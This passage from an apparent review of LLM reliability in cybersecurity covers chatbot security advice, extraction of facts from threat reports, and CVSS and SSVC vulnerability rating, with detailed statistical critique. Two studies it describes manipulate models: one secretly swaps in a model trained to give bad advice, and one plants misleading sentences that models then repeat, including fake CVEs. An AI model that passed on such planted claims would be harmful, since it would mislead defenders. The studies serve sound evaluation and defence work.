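Models can remove most dead links if they check their own work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works and looks for an archived copy. GPT-5.1's share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged. The program can't check whether a page supports the answer, so it wouldn't have caught the mistake about bookmarks.

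### Security advice from newer models

More recent tests have used real people's questions instead of a list of myths. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice from a public collection of chatbot conversations and put each one ten times to each of five models. The three commercial models could search the web. Graders marked the replies out of 10 against a checklist, with 7 counting as good. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 on 98% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. Qwen 3 and Llama 4, which anyone can download, did so on 77% and 47%.

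These figures are much better than the 2023 ones, but the scoring was more lenient. A model that gave nine replies worth 9 points and one worth 2 would average 8.3 and pass, whereas Chen and colleagues failed a chatbot for one bad reply in five. The graders were the three commercial models themselves, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave their own replies the highest marks. Averaging the three graders' scores reduces that bias, but the results may still favour the commercial models over the other two.

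Highly rated replies could also contradict each other. Asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 replied in one run that HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms the site's domain name, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9. Llama 4's replies were the most consistent but had the lowest quality, so getting the same answer twice is poor evidence that it is right.

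*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) found more problems. The researchers adapted 450 questions from Reddit on topics such as scams, stalking and hacked accounts, and asked each of 18 models every question five times. Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question, awarding points for including important facts and for avoiding harmful or false statements, so a model that denied everything would do badly. The average score was 82%, but 14% of replies scored below 65%. That share ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 36% for Qwen 3. Tone and clarity also earned points, so a low score doesn't always mean false advice.

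Some of the weak replies gave false reassurance. One user asked about copying a file into an encrypted vault and securely deleting it. The models' answers covered the benefits of a vault but left out the warning that the original file would remain outside it. The average score on this question was 53%. If a hospital employee followed such advice with a list of patients, anyone with access to the computer could still read the original.

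*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were good at recalling facts and recognizing known flaws, but much worse at judging designs and creating secure systems. Their answers contained 51 recurring misconceptions. A model that rejects a familiar myth when asked about it may therefore still make security mistakes when working on a design.

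### Why lay readers miss wrong advice

A chatbot's wrong answers are as well written as its right ones, so a reader can't spot a mistake from the writing. The nurse would need the knowledge she was asking for. On a public forum, somebody else might correct a bad answer, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. She will probably ask only once, so she won't see the contradictions that repeated queries reveal. She also won't get quick feedback, because a laptop with a bad setting usually works normally until someone attacks it.

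Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed how people handle such advice by asking 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

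Participants' prior knowledge affected which advice they trusted. Most distrusted the advice to disable the automatic screen lock because it clashed with common sense. More of them trusted the antivirus advice, which came with the plausible reason that one program might catch malware another had missed. Distrust didn't always protect participants, as one had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway, having never configured a firewall.

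Participants found it hard to resist the chatbot's advice, since they couldn't look anything up online and were told to consult it. Because the experiment had 15 participants and used deliberately bad advice, its results can't show how often ordinary users come to harm. But the chatbot meant to give good advice also made an unplanned mistake. It told some participants that they could keep two antivirus programs if they used one only for manual scans, and none of them questioned it.

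## Extracting facts from threat reports

Extracting facts from a threat report should be easier for a chatbot than answering a question about private browsing from its training, because the facts are usually on the page. The hospital's staff want four facts from Tuesday's report: the attacking group, the campaign's start date, the exploited CVEs and the attack vector. But the page usually also contains plausible wrong answers, such as CVE numbers from the group's earlier campaigns.

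### From single sentences to whole reports

Mezzi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had made the task too easy. They listed three studies with precision between 0.83 and 0.89, on inputs averaging 18 to 106 words. By comparison, the US government's emergency directive on the SolarWinds attack has 1,764 words. In their own test, on 350 reports averaging 3,009 words, they reported a precision of 0.76.

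The drop from 0.89 to 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three earlier figures don't show how well a modern LLM handles short inputs. They come from 2020 and 2022 papers that introduced datasets for entity recognition, the task of labelling names in single sentences.

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected the 350 reports for *Software Updates Strategies*, a study of how quickly companies need to install updates. The reports cover campaigns by 86 groups from 2008 to 2020. Two researchers independently read each report and recorded the date, the CVE numbers and the attack vectors, and a third resolved the differences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 1 for CVE numbers, 0.976 for dates and 0.863 for attack vectors. Of the 42 disagreements, 27 were about attack vectors, because the researchers had to decide which standard category fit each report's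 description.

These gold labels are careful, but they combine information from several reports. When two reports linked a group's campaign to different CVEs, Di Tizio and colleagues recorded both. A model given only one of those reports can't find the other CVE and may lose marks for omitting it.

Di Tizio and colleagues read the reports by hand because software that scans for CVE numbers collects all of them, including those that a human reader would recognise as belonging to a past campaign. They found, for example, that an earlier, partly automated dataset tied several CVEs to a group called admin@338 because they appeared in a report on the Poison Ivy malware, although the report described campaigns by several attackers.

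### Three models on 350 reports

Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. With instructions only, the models achieved the following precision and recall:

| Fact | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Attacking group | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| CVE numbers | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
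| Attack vector | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

Precision and recall are equal in the top two rows because each report has one right answer and the model gives one answer. A wrong group name therefore counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The campaign scores are 12 to 15 points lower than the group scores because the start date must also be right.

The models missed 10% to 13% of the correct CVE numbers, and about three in ten of the numbers they reported were wrong. This is too many errors for a program that orders patches without a human check. An analyst who uses the output as a first draft might still save time, but the study didn't measure that.

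Mezzi and colleagues' results for solved examples and fine-tuning are mixed, although they conclude that neither seems to help. Adding examples to the prompt improved CVE extraction for all three models, raising F1 from 0.76 to 0.82 for GPT-4o, from 0.78 to 0.81 for Gemini and from 0.80 to 0.85 for Mistral. It lowered all three models' F1 for naming the group by 0.03 to 0.07. Across the twelve combinations of model and fact, F1 rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The researchers tested the prompts with examples on the 30% of reports they had set aside, or about 105. On a test of that size, a score of 0.82 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

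Fine-tuning lowered F1 in ten of the twelve combinations. The clearest exception was Gemini on attack vectors, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.87. On CVE numbers, fine-tuning raised Gemini's precision from 0.69 to 0.81 but lowered its recall from 0.90 to 0.63, so it missed more than a third of the exploited vulnerabilities. For the hospital, those misses would probably be worse than a few false leads.

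The other fine-tuning results need confirmation. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores, to two decimals, on all four facts. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The possible error affects the largest drop that Mezzi and colleagues report, in which both models fell to 0.68 on group names.

Fine-tuning also worked well for Jin and Shin (2026), who trained models in *ARBITRA* to identify which techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them, appear in a report. On 31 test reports, fine-tuning raised the precision of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 0.32 to 0.68 and its recall from 0.32 to 0.53. Every technique in the test also appeared in the training data, an advantage that a working analyst can't count on.

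The three models that Mezzi and colleagues tested were much worse at identifying CVE numbers without a report. Given only a group's name and description, Mistral was the best at listing the CVEs the group had exploited, with a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.17. GPT-4o scored 0.10 and 0.06. The models did better at naming a group's country, with correct answers for 70% to 78% of groups. Hospital staff who want to know which vulnerabilities a group uses would do better to paste in a report than to rely on the model's memory.

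### Ten runs with nearly the same score

To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran the few-shot and fine-tuned models ten times on the same inputs. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. They computed an interval for the average score with the resampling method described earlier.

The intervals were narrow. The researchers report that the widest for extraction was 0.02, but their table includes one of 0.03, for the recall of fine-tuned GPT-4o on CVE numbers (0.71 to 0.74). For group names with examples in the prompt, all three intervals had zero width after rounding. Mezzi and colleagues count any width above zero as a lack of consistency, which is a very strict standard. Most people would be satisfied with a test that gave 0.73 one day and 0.74 the next. The models were less stable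 when they worked from memory, with intervals up to 0.06 wide.

However, we can learn little from a narrow interval about what happens to a single report. The interval describes the average of ten runs, which varies less than a single run by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. An interval 0.02 wide for the average therefore corresponds to a range of about 0.06 for individual runs.

As with the ten alerts, the average doesn't show which reports the model got wrong. A model that names the right group in 88 of 105 reports scores 0.84, and it scores the same in the next run whether it gets the same 17 reports wrong or 17 different ones. In the second case, 34 reports, nearly a third of the test, have switched between right and wrong, but the interval is the same. The researchers could have distinguished the two cases by counting the reports on which all ten answers agreed, but they published only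 the averages.

### GPT-4o's confidence

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other models did not provide the necessary probabilities. They calculated the confidence for a field by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This makes long answers look less certain. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a three-token name gets a confidence of 0.91 and a ten-token name gets 0.74.

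With instructions only, the expected calibration error was 0.13 for attack vectors, 0.16 for groups, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for CVE numbers. Adding examples increased all four errors, and the error for CVE numbers reached 0.35. Fine-tuning reduced the error for CVE numbers to 0.18 but increased it for the other three, up to 0.48 for campaigns.

The Brier score for CVE numbers was 0.32 with instructions only, worse than the 0.25 that a fixed confidence of 0.50 would give. Attack vectors had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, 0.46. Their calibration error may have been low because opposite errors within a bin cancelled out, as they did with the ten alerts.

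The paper calls the models overconfident, but neither measure shows whether their confidence was too high or too low. Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap of 0.48 for campaigns after fine-tuning. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time there, and confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence alone could produce a gap of at most 0.42. The evidence that GPT-4o's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy is still strong. Together with the error rates, it supports the word "unreliable" in the paper's title much better than the ten repeated runs do.

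### One correct CVE among fifteen

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, returned to the same collection of reports with newer models. Two were the cheapest versions from their vendors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The third, GPT-6.1-Sol, was there to show whether a stronger model would do better. On the 93 test reports, recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 and precision from 0.06 to 0.34. The two cheaper models had the following precision and recall:

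| Fact | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| CVE numbers | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.88 |
| Attack technique | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.81 |

GPT-6.1-Sol had the same problem with CVE numbers, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90.

GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1 CVE numbers per report, while the gold labels contained at most two. If a campaign exploited one vulnerability and the model reports fifteen, including the right one, the scores are:

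Precision = 1 / 15 = 0.067

Recall = 1 / 1 = 1.00

F1 = 2 × 0.067 × 1.00 / 1.067 = 0.125

GLM's actual F1 was 0.129. If the hospital's staff spent ten minutes on each CVE number, the report would take them two and a half hours, and only ten minutes of that would go to a vulnerability used in the attack. Often the right answer is no CVE at all, since many attackers persuade someone to open a file instead. Di Tizio and colleagues recorded at least one exploited vulnerability for 162 campaigns and none for 190.

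Qian's precision figures pool the answers from all reports, which gives a lot of weight to a few long lists. Suppose nine reports yield one CVE each, all correct, and a tenth yields 141, of which one is correct. The pooled precision is 10 out of 150, or 0.067, even though the answers for nine of the ten reports are perfect. In Qian's test the errors were more widespread, since the average F1 for CVE numbers was still only about 0.22 when every report counted equally.

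### Background mentions and hallucinations

Qian found that 99.7% to 99.8% of the wrong CVE numbers appeared somewhere in the report, so very few were hallucinations, though people often assume such errors are. The hospital's staff would catch almost none of them by searching the report for the number.

To find out what the wrong answers were, Qian drew a sample of 360 extracted items, covering groups, CVEs and techniques from the two cheaper models. Annotators judged whether each item appeared in the text, whether it belonged to the incident, and whether the model had connected it to the incident correctly. Because the sample deliberately contained too many rare cases, Qian then weighted the results to match the full output:

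| What the extracted item was | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| Background mention, not part of this incident | 65.6% |
| Part of the incident but missing from the gold labels | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| In the gold labels but judged not part of the incident | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Unresolved or wrongly connected | 0.6% |

Qian classes 65.6% of the false positives as background mentions, 19.9% as gaps in the gold labels and 1.2% as hallucinations, meaning items the text doesn't support. But the column adds up to 100% only with the correct items included, so these must be shares of everything the models extracted. Among the false positives alone, the shares are about 75%, 23% and 1.4%. Background mentions outnumber hallucinations by more than fifty to one whichever total is used. The 1.2% is a lower bound, because the check for whether the text mentioned an item was deliberately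 lenient.

Because the gold labels have gaps, the precision scores somewhat understate the models' performance. An item that belongs to the incident may well be useful to an analyst even if Di Tizio and colleagues did not list it. But even if all such items counted as correct, precision would be only about 30%.

Two LLMs from other vendors labelled every item in this study, and a third settled 36 hard disagreements. The first two agreed well on whether an item belonged to the incident, with a kappa of 0.79 when borderline cases were left out and 0.68 when they were included. Agreement between two LLMs is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts, because both LLMs may misread a passage in the same way. They might also share the weakness under study and mistake a background mention for part of the attack, in which case 65.6% would be too low. Qian plans to have humans check part of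 the sample. The annotators don't affect the finding that nearly all the false CVE numbers appear in the reports, which needs only a text search.

Better instructions fixed part of the problem. When Qian told the two cheaper models to return only an incident's main entities, their average F1 rose by 0.11 and 0.17 for groups, but by less than 0.02 for CVE numbers. Limiting DeepSeek to three items per report raised its pooled precision on CVE numbers from 0.06 to 0.38, but the average F1 hardly changed, because the model listed fewer items without getting much better at choosing them.

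### Why 0.70 and 0.07 can't be compared

Mezzi and colleagues reported a precision of about 0.70 for CVE numbers in 2025, and Qian reported about 0.07 in 2026 on nearly the same reports. The two studies scored answers differently, so the drop does not mean that models became ten times worse. Mezzi and colleagues asked for the vulnerabilities exploited in the campaign and scored the answers against that short list. Qian counted every mention that a model returned as a separate prediction, although the gold labels still contained only the main entities. The scores for attack vectors are even less comparable, because the two studies used different gold labels for them.

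A small change in the matching rule can affect a model's score. When Qian accepted groups' alternative names, such as "Winnti Group" for APT41, DeepSeek's precision on group names rose from 0.39 to 0.57 in one check, although its output had not changed.

*Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) measured this effect on a related task, extracting statements such as "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". It scored one fixed set of extracted statements under seven published or plausible matching rules. F1 ranged from 0.16 under the strictest rule to 0.70 under the most lenient. A reader who saw those two scores in different papers would assume they came from different systems. The same caution applies to scores from broader benchmarks such as CTIBench and AthenaBench.

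In both studies, the models found most of the correct CVE numbers but also added too many incorrect ones.

### Long reports and irrelevant text

Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant information in real reports, which a model easily confuses with the facts it needs to extract. They illustrate this with a model that extracts everything correctly from one paragraph but makes mistakes on the full document. But the full document is also longer, and they did not compare short and long reports within their collection, so we can't tell from their results whether the errors come from the length or from the content of the extra pages.

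Jin and Shin came closer to isolating the cause. They mixed sentences from unrelated reports into their 31 reports and left the gold labels unchanged. GPT-5.5's precision fell from 0.34 to 0.28 and its recall from 0.56 to 0.50. The added sentences made the text both longer and less relevant, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

The same study compared GPT-5.5, which read each report whole, with older language software that worked sentence by sentence. On the 31 original reports, the older software did much better, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.41. On a second set of 34 reports, GPT-5.5 did better, with 0.60 against 0.54, so reading a whole report at once is not always a disadvantage.

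Other evidence on the effect of length is mixed. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tested models on malicious scripts and found that longer inputs generally lowered recall and caused more failed responses, but program code is very different from a written report. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) studied 90 reports on three well-known attacks and found that longer, more technical reports gave better results. However, it ranked reports by how many techniques the software correctly found in each, and a long report has more techniques to find. It also found that combining the results from several reports on one attack gave better coverage than single reports usually do. The eight LLM-based methods had a median recall of 57% on the combined reports, compared with 44% on single reports from other datasets.

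The evidence that irrelevant text hurts extraction is stronger than the evidence that length alone does. If irrelevant text is the bigger problem, the hospital's staff would gain more from deleting a report's section on the group's history than from shortening its account of the attack, but none of these studies tested this.

### Using repetition to decide what to check

A model that returns fifteen CVE numbers would be more useful if it could list the most likely ones first, but asking it how sure it is hardly helps. The two cheaper models in Qian's study rated their confidence from 0 to 100. More than 97% of the ratings were 80 or higher, but only 5% to 32% of the answers were correct, depending on the type of fact.

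Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of whether an extracted item is correct than the model's stated confidence does. Qian ran each extraction five more times with some randomness switched on and scored each item by how often it came back, a method called self-consistency. A CVE number that appears in all five runs scores 1.0, and one that appears in a single run scores 0.2. For CVE numbers, the calibration error of these scores was between 0.16 and 0.21, compared with 0.84 or more for stated confidence.

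Precision was 0.17 to 0.19 among the 30% of CVE numbers that came back most often, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 overall. More than four in five of these were still wrong, so the staff would have to check them, but they could use the ranking to decide when to stop checking. In Qian's simulation, checking the top 20% was enough to find 96% of the correct CVE numbers. If ten reports yielded 150 numbers, nine of them correct, the staff could check the top 30 and expect to find nearly all nine. Qian did not time real analysts, and the cut-off would need adjusting for a different collection of reports.

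The method was much less reliable for group names, where 11 of the first 13 items in one ranking were wrong. How often a name occurred in the report was a better signal, probably because a report repeatedly mentions its main subject. Counting occurrences made the ranking of attack techniques slightly worse. Reports tend to describe a technique in ordinary words, such as "a malicious link in the email", without using its official name.

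Qian also had the models check their own answers. DeepSeek marked 93.3% of the correct group names as related to the incident, but also 92.5% of the wrong names that appeared in the text. GLM did better, marking 87.1% of the correct names and 50.1% of the wrong ones as related.

### One misleading sentence

Repetition measures whether a model reads a report the same way each time. If the report contains a false statement, the model can repeat it five times out of five. Qian tested this by adding one sentence at a time to 45 reports and running the two cheaper models again:

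| Added sentence | Result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the attackers used a fake CVE | Model reports the fake CVE | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames a different organisation | Model names that organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Retracts the real CVE | Model drops the real CVE | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Mentions a fake CVE as unrelated to the case | Model reports the fake CVE | 26.7% | 4.5% |

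The models' stated confidence was about the same for the fake CVE numbers as for the real ones. With both models, the fake numbers also appeared in an average of 89% of the repeated runs, so ranking CVE numbers by how often they appeared would probably have put the fake ones near the top of the staff's list.

Whether the first three rows count as errors depends partly on what one expects from extraction. If a report says that the attackers used a certain CVE, a model that returns it has done what the staff asked, and a human reader with no other source might well do the same. The last row shows plain misreading, because the added sentence stated that the vulnerability had nothing to do with the case. DeepSeek still reported it in about 12 of the 45 reports, while GLM did so in about two.

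Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, but Jin and Shin ran a similar one on GPT-5.5. After they inserted plausible claims about techniques that the attackers had not used, GPT-5.5's precision fell from 0.34 to 0.27. In their own system, three fine-tuned models propose techniques and then generate arguments for and against each disputed one, citing the report. Its precision fell less, from 0.72 to 0.66.

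Such arguments can expose a claim that the rest of the report doesn't support, but not an error that runs through the whole report, because all three models read the same text. Someone has to check an extracted fact against a second source, such as the software vendor's announcement, before the hospital patches a server or blames a group based on it.

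## Rating how serious a vulnerability is

The hospital's staff can use a correct CVE number to identify a flaw, but not to decide whether to fix it before applying the forty other patches in the queue. Most of those patches can probably wait, since attackers exploit 2% to 7% of vulnerabilities, according to *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025).

Defenders have long relied on public ratings to find that small share. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. According to NIST (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025 and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have prioritised records that meet certain criteria, and they no longer routinely score flaws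 that the submitting organisation has already scored. A model that could rate a flaw from its description would be useful, if its ratings were good enough.

### Eight judgements and one formula

The most common rating is the CVSS base score. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines it as a measure of severity based on characteristics that don't change over time, assuming a reasonable worst case across the places where the software runs. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or what the software does for a particular organization, such as a hospital, but optional metrics can adjust for both.

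A scorer chooses one option for each of eight metrics, and most options carry a numerical weight. Monday's flaw, which lets anyone who can reach the file-transfer server over the internet run commands on it, gets these ratings:

| Metric | What it records | Options and weights | Monday's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | network |
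| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | low 0.77, high 0.44 | low |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | none |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something, such as open a file | none 0.85, required 0.62 | none |
| Scope | Whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | unchanged, changed | unchanged |
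| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much the attacker can read, alter or shut down | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | high for all three |

For a flaw with unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this calculation:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISC = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISC

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

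A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope is changed, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC − 0.02)¹⁵, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 before applying the cap, and the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

For Monday's flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Base score = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

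If a chatbot misreads the privileges as "low", exploitability falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. If it misreads them as "high", the score falls to 7.2. Under CVSS, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, so with either mistake the flaw would no longer be rated critical. A hospital that patches critical flaws first would then delay fixing one that anyone on the internet can exploit.

How much a mistake changes the score depends on the other seven ratings. If the chatbot rated the availability impact of Monday's flaw as "none" instead of "high", the score would fall only to 9.1. A similar flaw that only let an attacker crash the server would score 7.5, and the same mistake would reduce it to 0.

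### A decision tree that ends in an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, produces an instruction instead of a number. The version that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2022), published has four decision points:

- Exploitation: no known attacks, a public proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), or active attacks.
- Automatable: whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in.
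- Technical impact: partial or total control of the vulnerable software.
- Mission and well-being: low, medium or high, depending on how far essential work relies on the software and how badly a compromise could hurt people.

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means doing the same but watching the flaw more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

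Monday's flaw is automatable and gives total control. Its CVSS base score is 9.8 everywhere, but the SSVC decision varies:

| Exploitation | Low mission impact | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act | Act |

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set their patching deadlines in a similar way. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* explains the rules, which keep the decision points on automation and technical impact and add two more. These are whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities and whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network. An agency with Monday's flaw on an exposed server would have three days to fix it, even if there were no known attacks. If a model wrongly judged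 that attackers couldn't automate the attack, the deadline would become 14 days. Agencies have to make many of these judgements themselves, because CISA provides SSVC values for only 45.8% of CVEs, according to the security company VulnCheck.

### Six models and 31,000 descriptions

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make the eight CVSS judgements from text alone. They gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019, with two solved examples in the prompt, and compared the models' answers with the ratings in the public CVE List.

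The researchers withheld the CVE numbers because a model might have memorized the published ratings that go with them. In a trial on 1,000 CVEs, including the numbers raised the scores sharply. Even without the numbers, a model could still match a description to a memorized rating.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a majority-class baseline, which is the score of a program that ignores the description and always gives the most common answer. The table shows the accuracy of the baseline and three of the models, in percent. The last column shows how much lower GPT-5's error rate is than the baseline's.

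| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 | Reduction in errors, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3 | 89.0 | 87.9 | 77.7 | 70 |
| Attack vector | 72.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 79.3 | 56 |
| Attack complexity | 83.9 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 5 |
| Integrity | 37.3 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Scope | 67.8 | 76.7 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 27 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 56.5 | 56 |
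| Privileges required | 49.5 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 58.7 | 44 |
| Availability | 39.7 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 47 |

GPT-5 averaged 79.0% over the eight metrics. Both GPT-5 and Gemini did best on user interaction and attack vector, and worst on privileges and availability. On privileges, the models often confused "low" with "none", the mistake that would lower Monday's flaw from 9.8 to 8.8.

GPT-5 rated attack complexity correctly for 84.7% of the flaws, but nearly 84% of them had the label "low". It therefore beat a program that always answers "low" by only 0.8 points, or about 250 of the 31,000 records, and the other five models did worse than that program. Those five may still be more useful, since the program never identifies a flaw that is hard to exploit. The program's F1, averaged over both answers and weighted by how common each is, would be about 0.76. The six models scored between 0.77 and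 0.82, so they had some ability to judge complexity, but not much.

GPT-5 was least accurate on availability, but it improved on the baseline by much more there than on scope.

Jafarikhah and colleagues report accuracy for each metric, but not how often a model got all eight right. If GPT-5's errors on different metrics were unrelated, it would have got all eight right for about 15% of the flaws. The real share is probably higher, because some ratings, such as confidentiality and integrity, tend to go together. It can't be higher than 68%, because GPT-5 rated availability correctly for only that share of the flaws.

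The models also tended to misrate the same vulnerabilities. All six gave the wrong availability rating for 28.7% of the CVEs, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if their errors were independent. When GPT-5 got the availability rating wrong, every other model was also wrong about nine times in ten, so comparing several models' answers would catch few of GPT-5's errors. When the researchers trained classifiers to combine the six sets of answers, average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5%.

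Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that the descriptions often lack the necessary details. For example, a description may show that an attacker can run commands but not whether the attacker has to log in first. Their explanation is plausible, but mistaken reference labels would produce the same pattern. The researchers also asked GPT-4o why it had misjudged a small sample of flaws, and it cited missing information, though a model's explanation of its own errors is weak evidence of their cause.

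Many of the errors made flaws look more serious than they were. The models often chose "network" when the attacker needed local access, and "none" for user interaction when the attack required a user's help. If Monday's flaw were exploitable only locally, it would score 8.4, but a model that chose "network" would score it 9.8.

### SSVC decisions by four low-cost models

Al Haddad and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on 384 vulnerabilities for which CISA had published SSVC values. They tried twelve prompting methods, including plain instructions, solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and asking the model to criticise its own answer. They ran every prompt three times for each of three imaginary employers (a country's only power company, a supermarket chain and a small-town leisure centre), for a total of 165,888 queries. The models chose a value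 for each decision point, and a program then applied the decision tree.

Gemini did best overall. Its highest F1 was 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automatable, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission and well-being. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from twelve prompting methods compared on the same 384 flaws. The exploitation score also partly measures how well Gemini reads, since the prompts included information about known exploits. Without that information, a model couldn't know about an attack that began yesterday. Prompts with solved examples generally worked better than those without.

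The low mission score may be due more to the test than to the models. CISA's data has no mission labels, because the right level depends on the organisation, so the researchers assigned one level to each employer. Every flaw at the power company counted as "high". But under CISA's guide, the level depends on what the vulnerable software does, and a program that prints the canteen menu isn't essential to generating electricity. A model that gave a flaw in that program a lower rating would have lost marks.

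The models' final decisions agreed poorly with the gold labels. In the power-company scenario, Cohen's kappa was between 0.06 and 0.10 for all four models, barely better than chance. A program that always chose "Track", the most common correct decision, would often be right but would have a kappa of 0. When near misses such as "Attend" for "Act" earned partial credit, only DeepSeek reached the range usually called fair.

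All four models overrated flaws more often than they underrated them. Gemini made about 22,200 of its 41,472 decisions correctly, or 54%. Another 29% were too urgent, leaving at most about 18% that were not urgent enough. The other three models made more overly urgent decisions than correct ones, but they underrated flaws less often than Gemini did.

One wrong answer can change a decision by two levels. At the power company, a flaw with no known exploit and only partial impact is rated "Track" if attackers can't automate the attack and "Attend" if they can.

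Overrating one flaw is usually safer than underrating it, but if a model overrates most flaws, its ratings no longer separate the urgent ones from the rest. If the model rates 30 of the hospital's 40 patches "Attend" or "Act", the staff still have to decide which of those to install first.

Newer models would probably do better, since Al Haddad and colleagues chose mostly cheap models that were already ageing in 2025. In the CVSS study, GPT-5's average accuracy was five to six points higher than GPT-4o's. But a public CVE record doesn't include what a server does for a particular hospital, so staff would have to supply that information even to a newer model.

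### Disagreement among human scorers

GPT-5's 79% on the CVSS metrics is less worrying the closer it is to the rate at which experts agree with one another. NIST has published comparisons of its analysts' ratings with those of the organisations that submitted the flaws. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026), 264 of 320 ratings match, or 82.5%. The match rate is 92.6% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) and 73.2% in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025). Across all three comparisons, which cover 100 flaws and 800 ratings, 83% of the ratings match.

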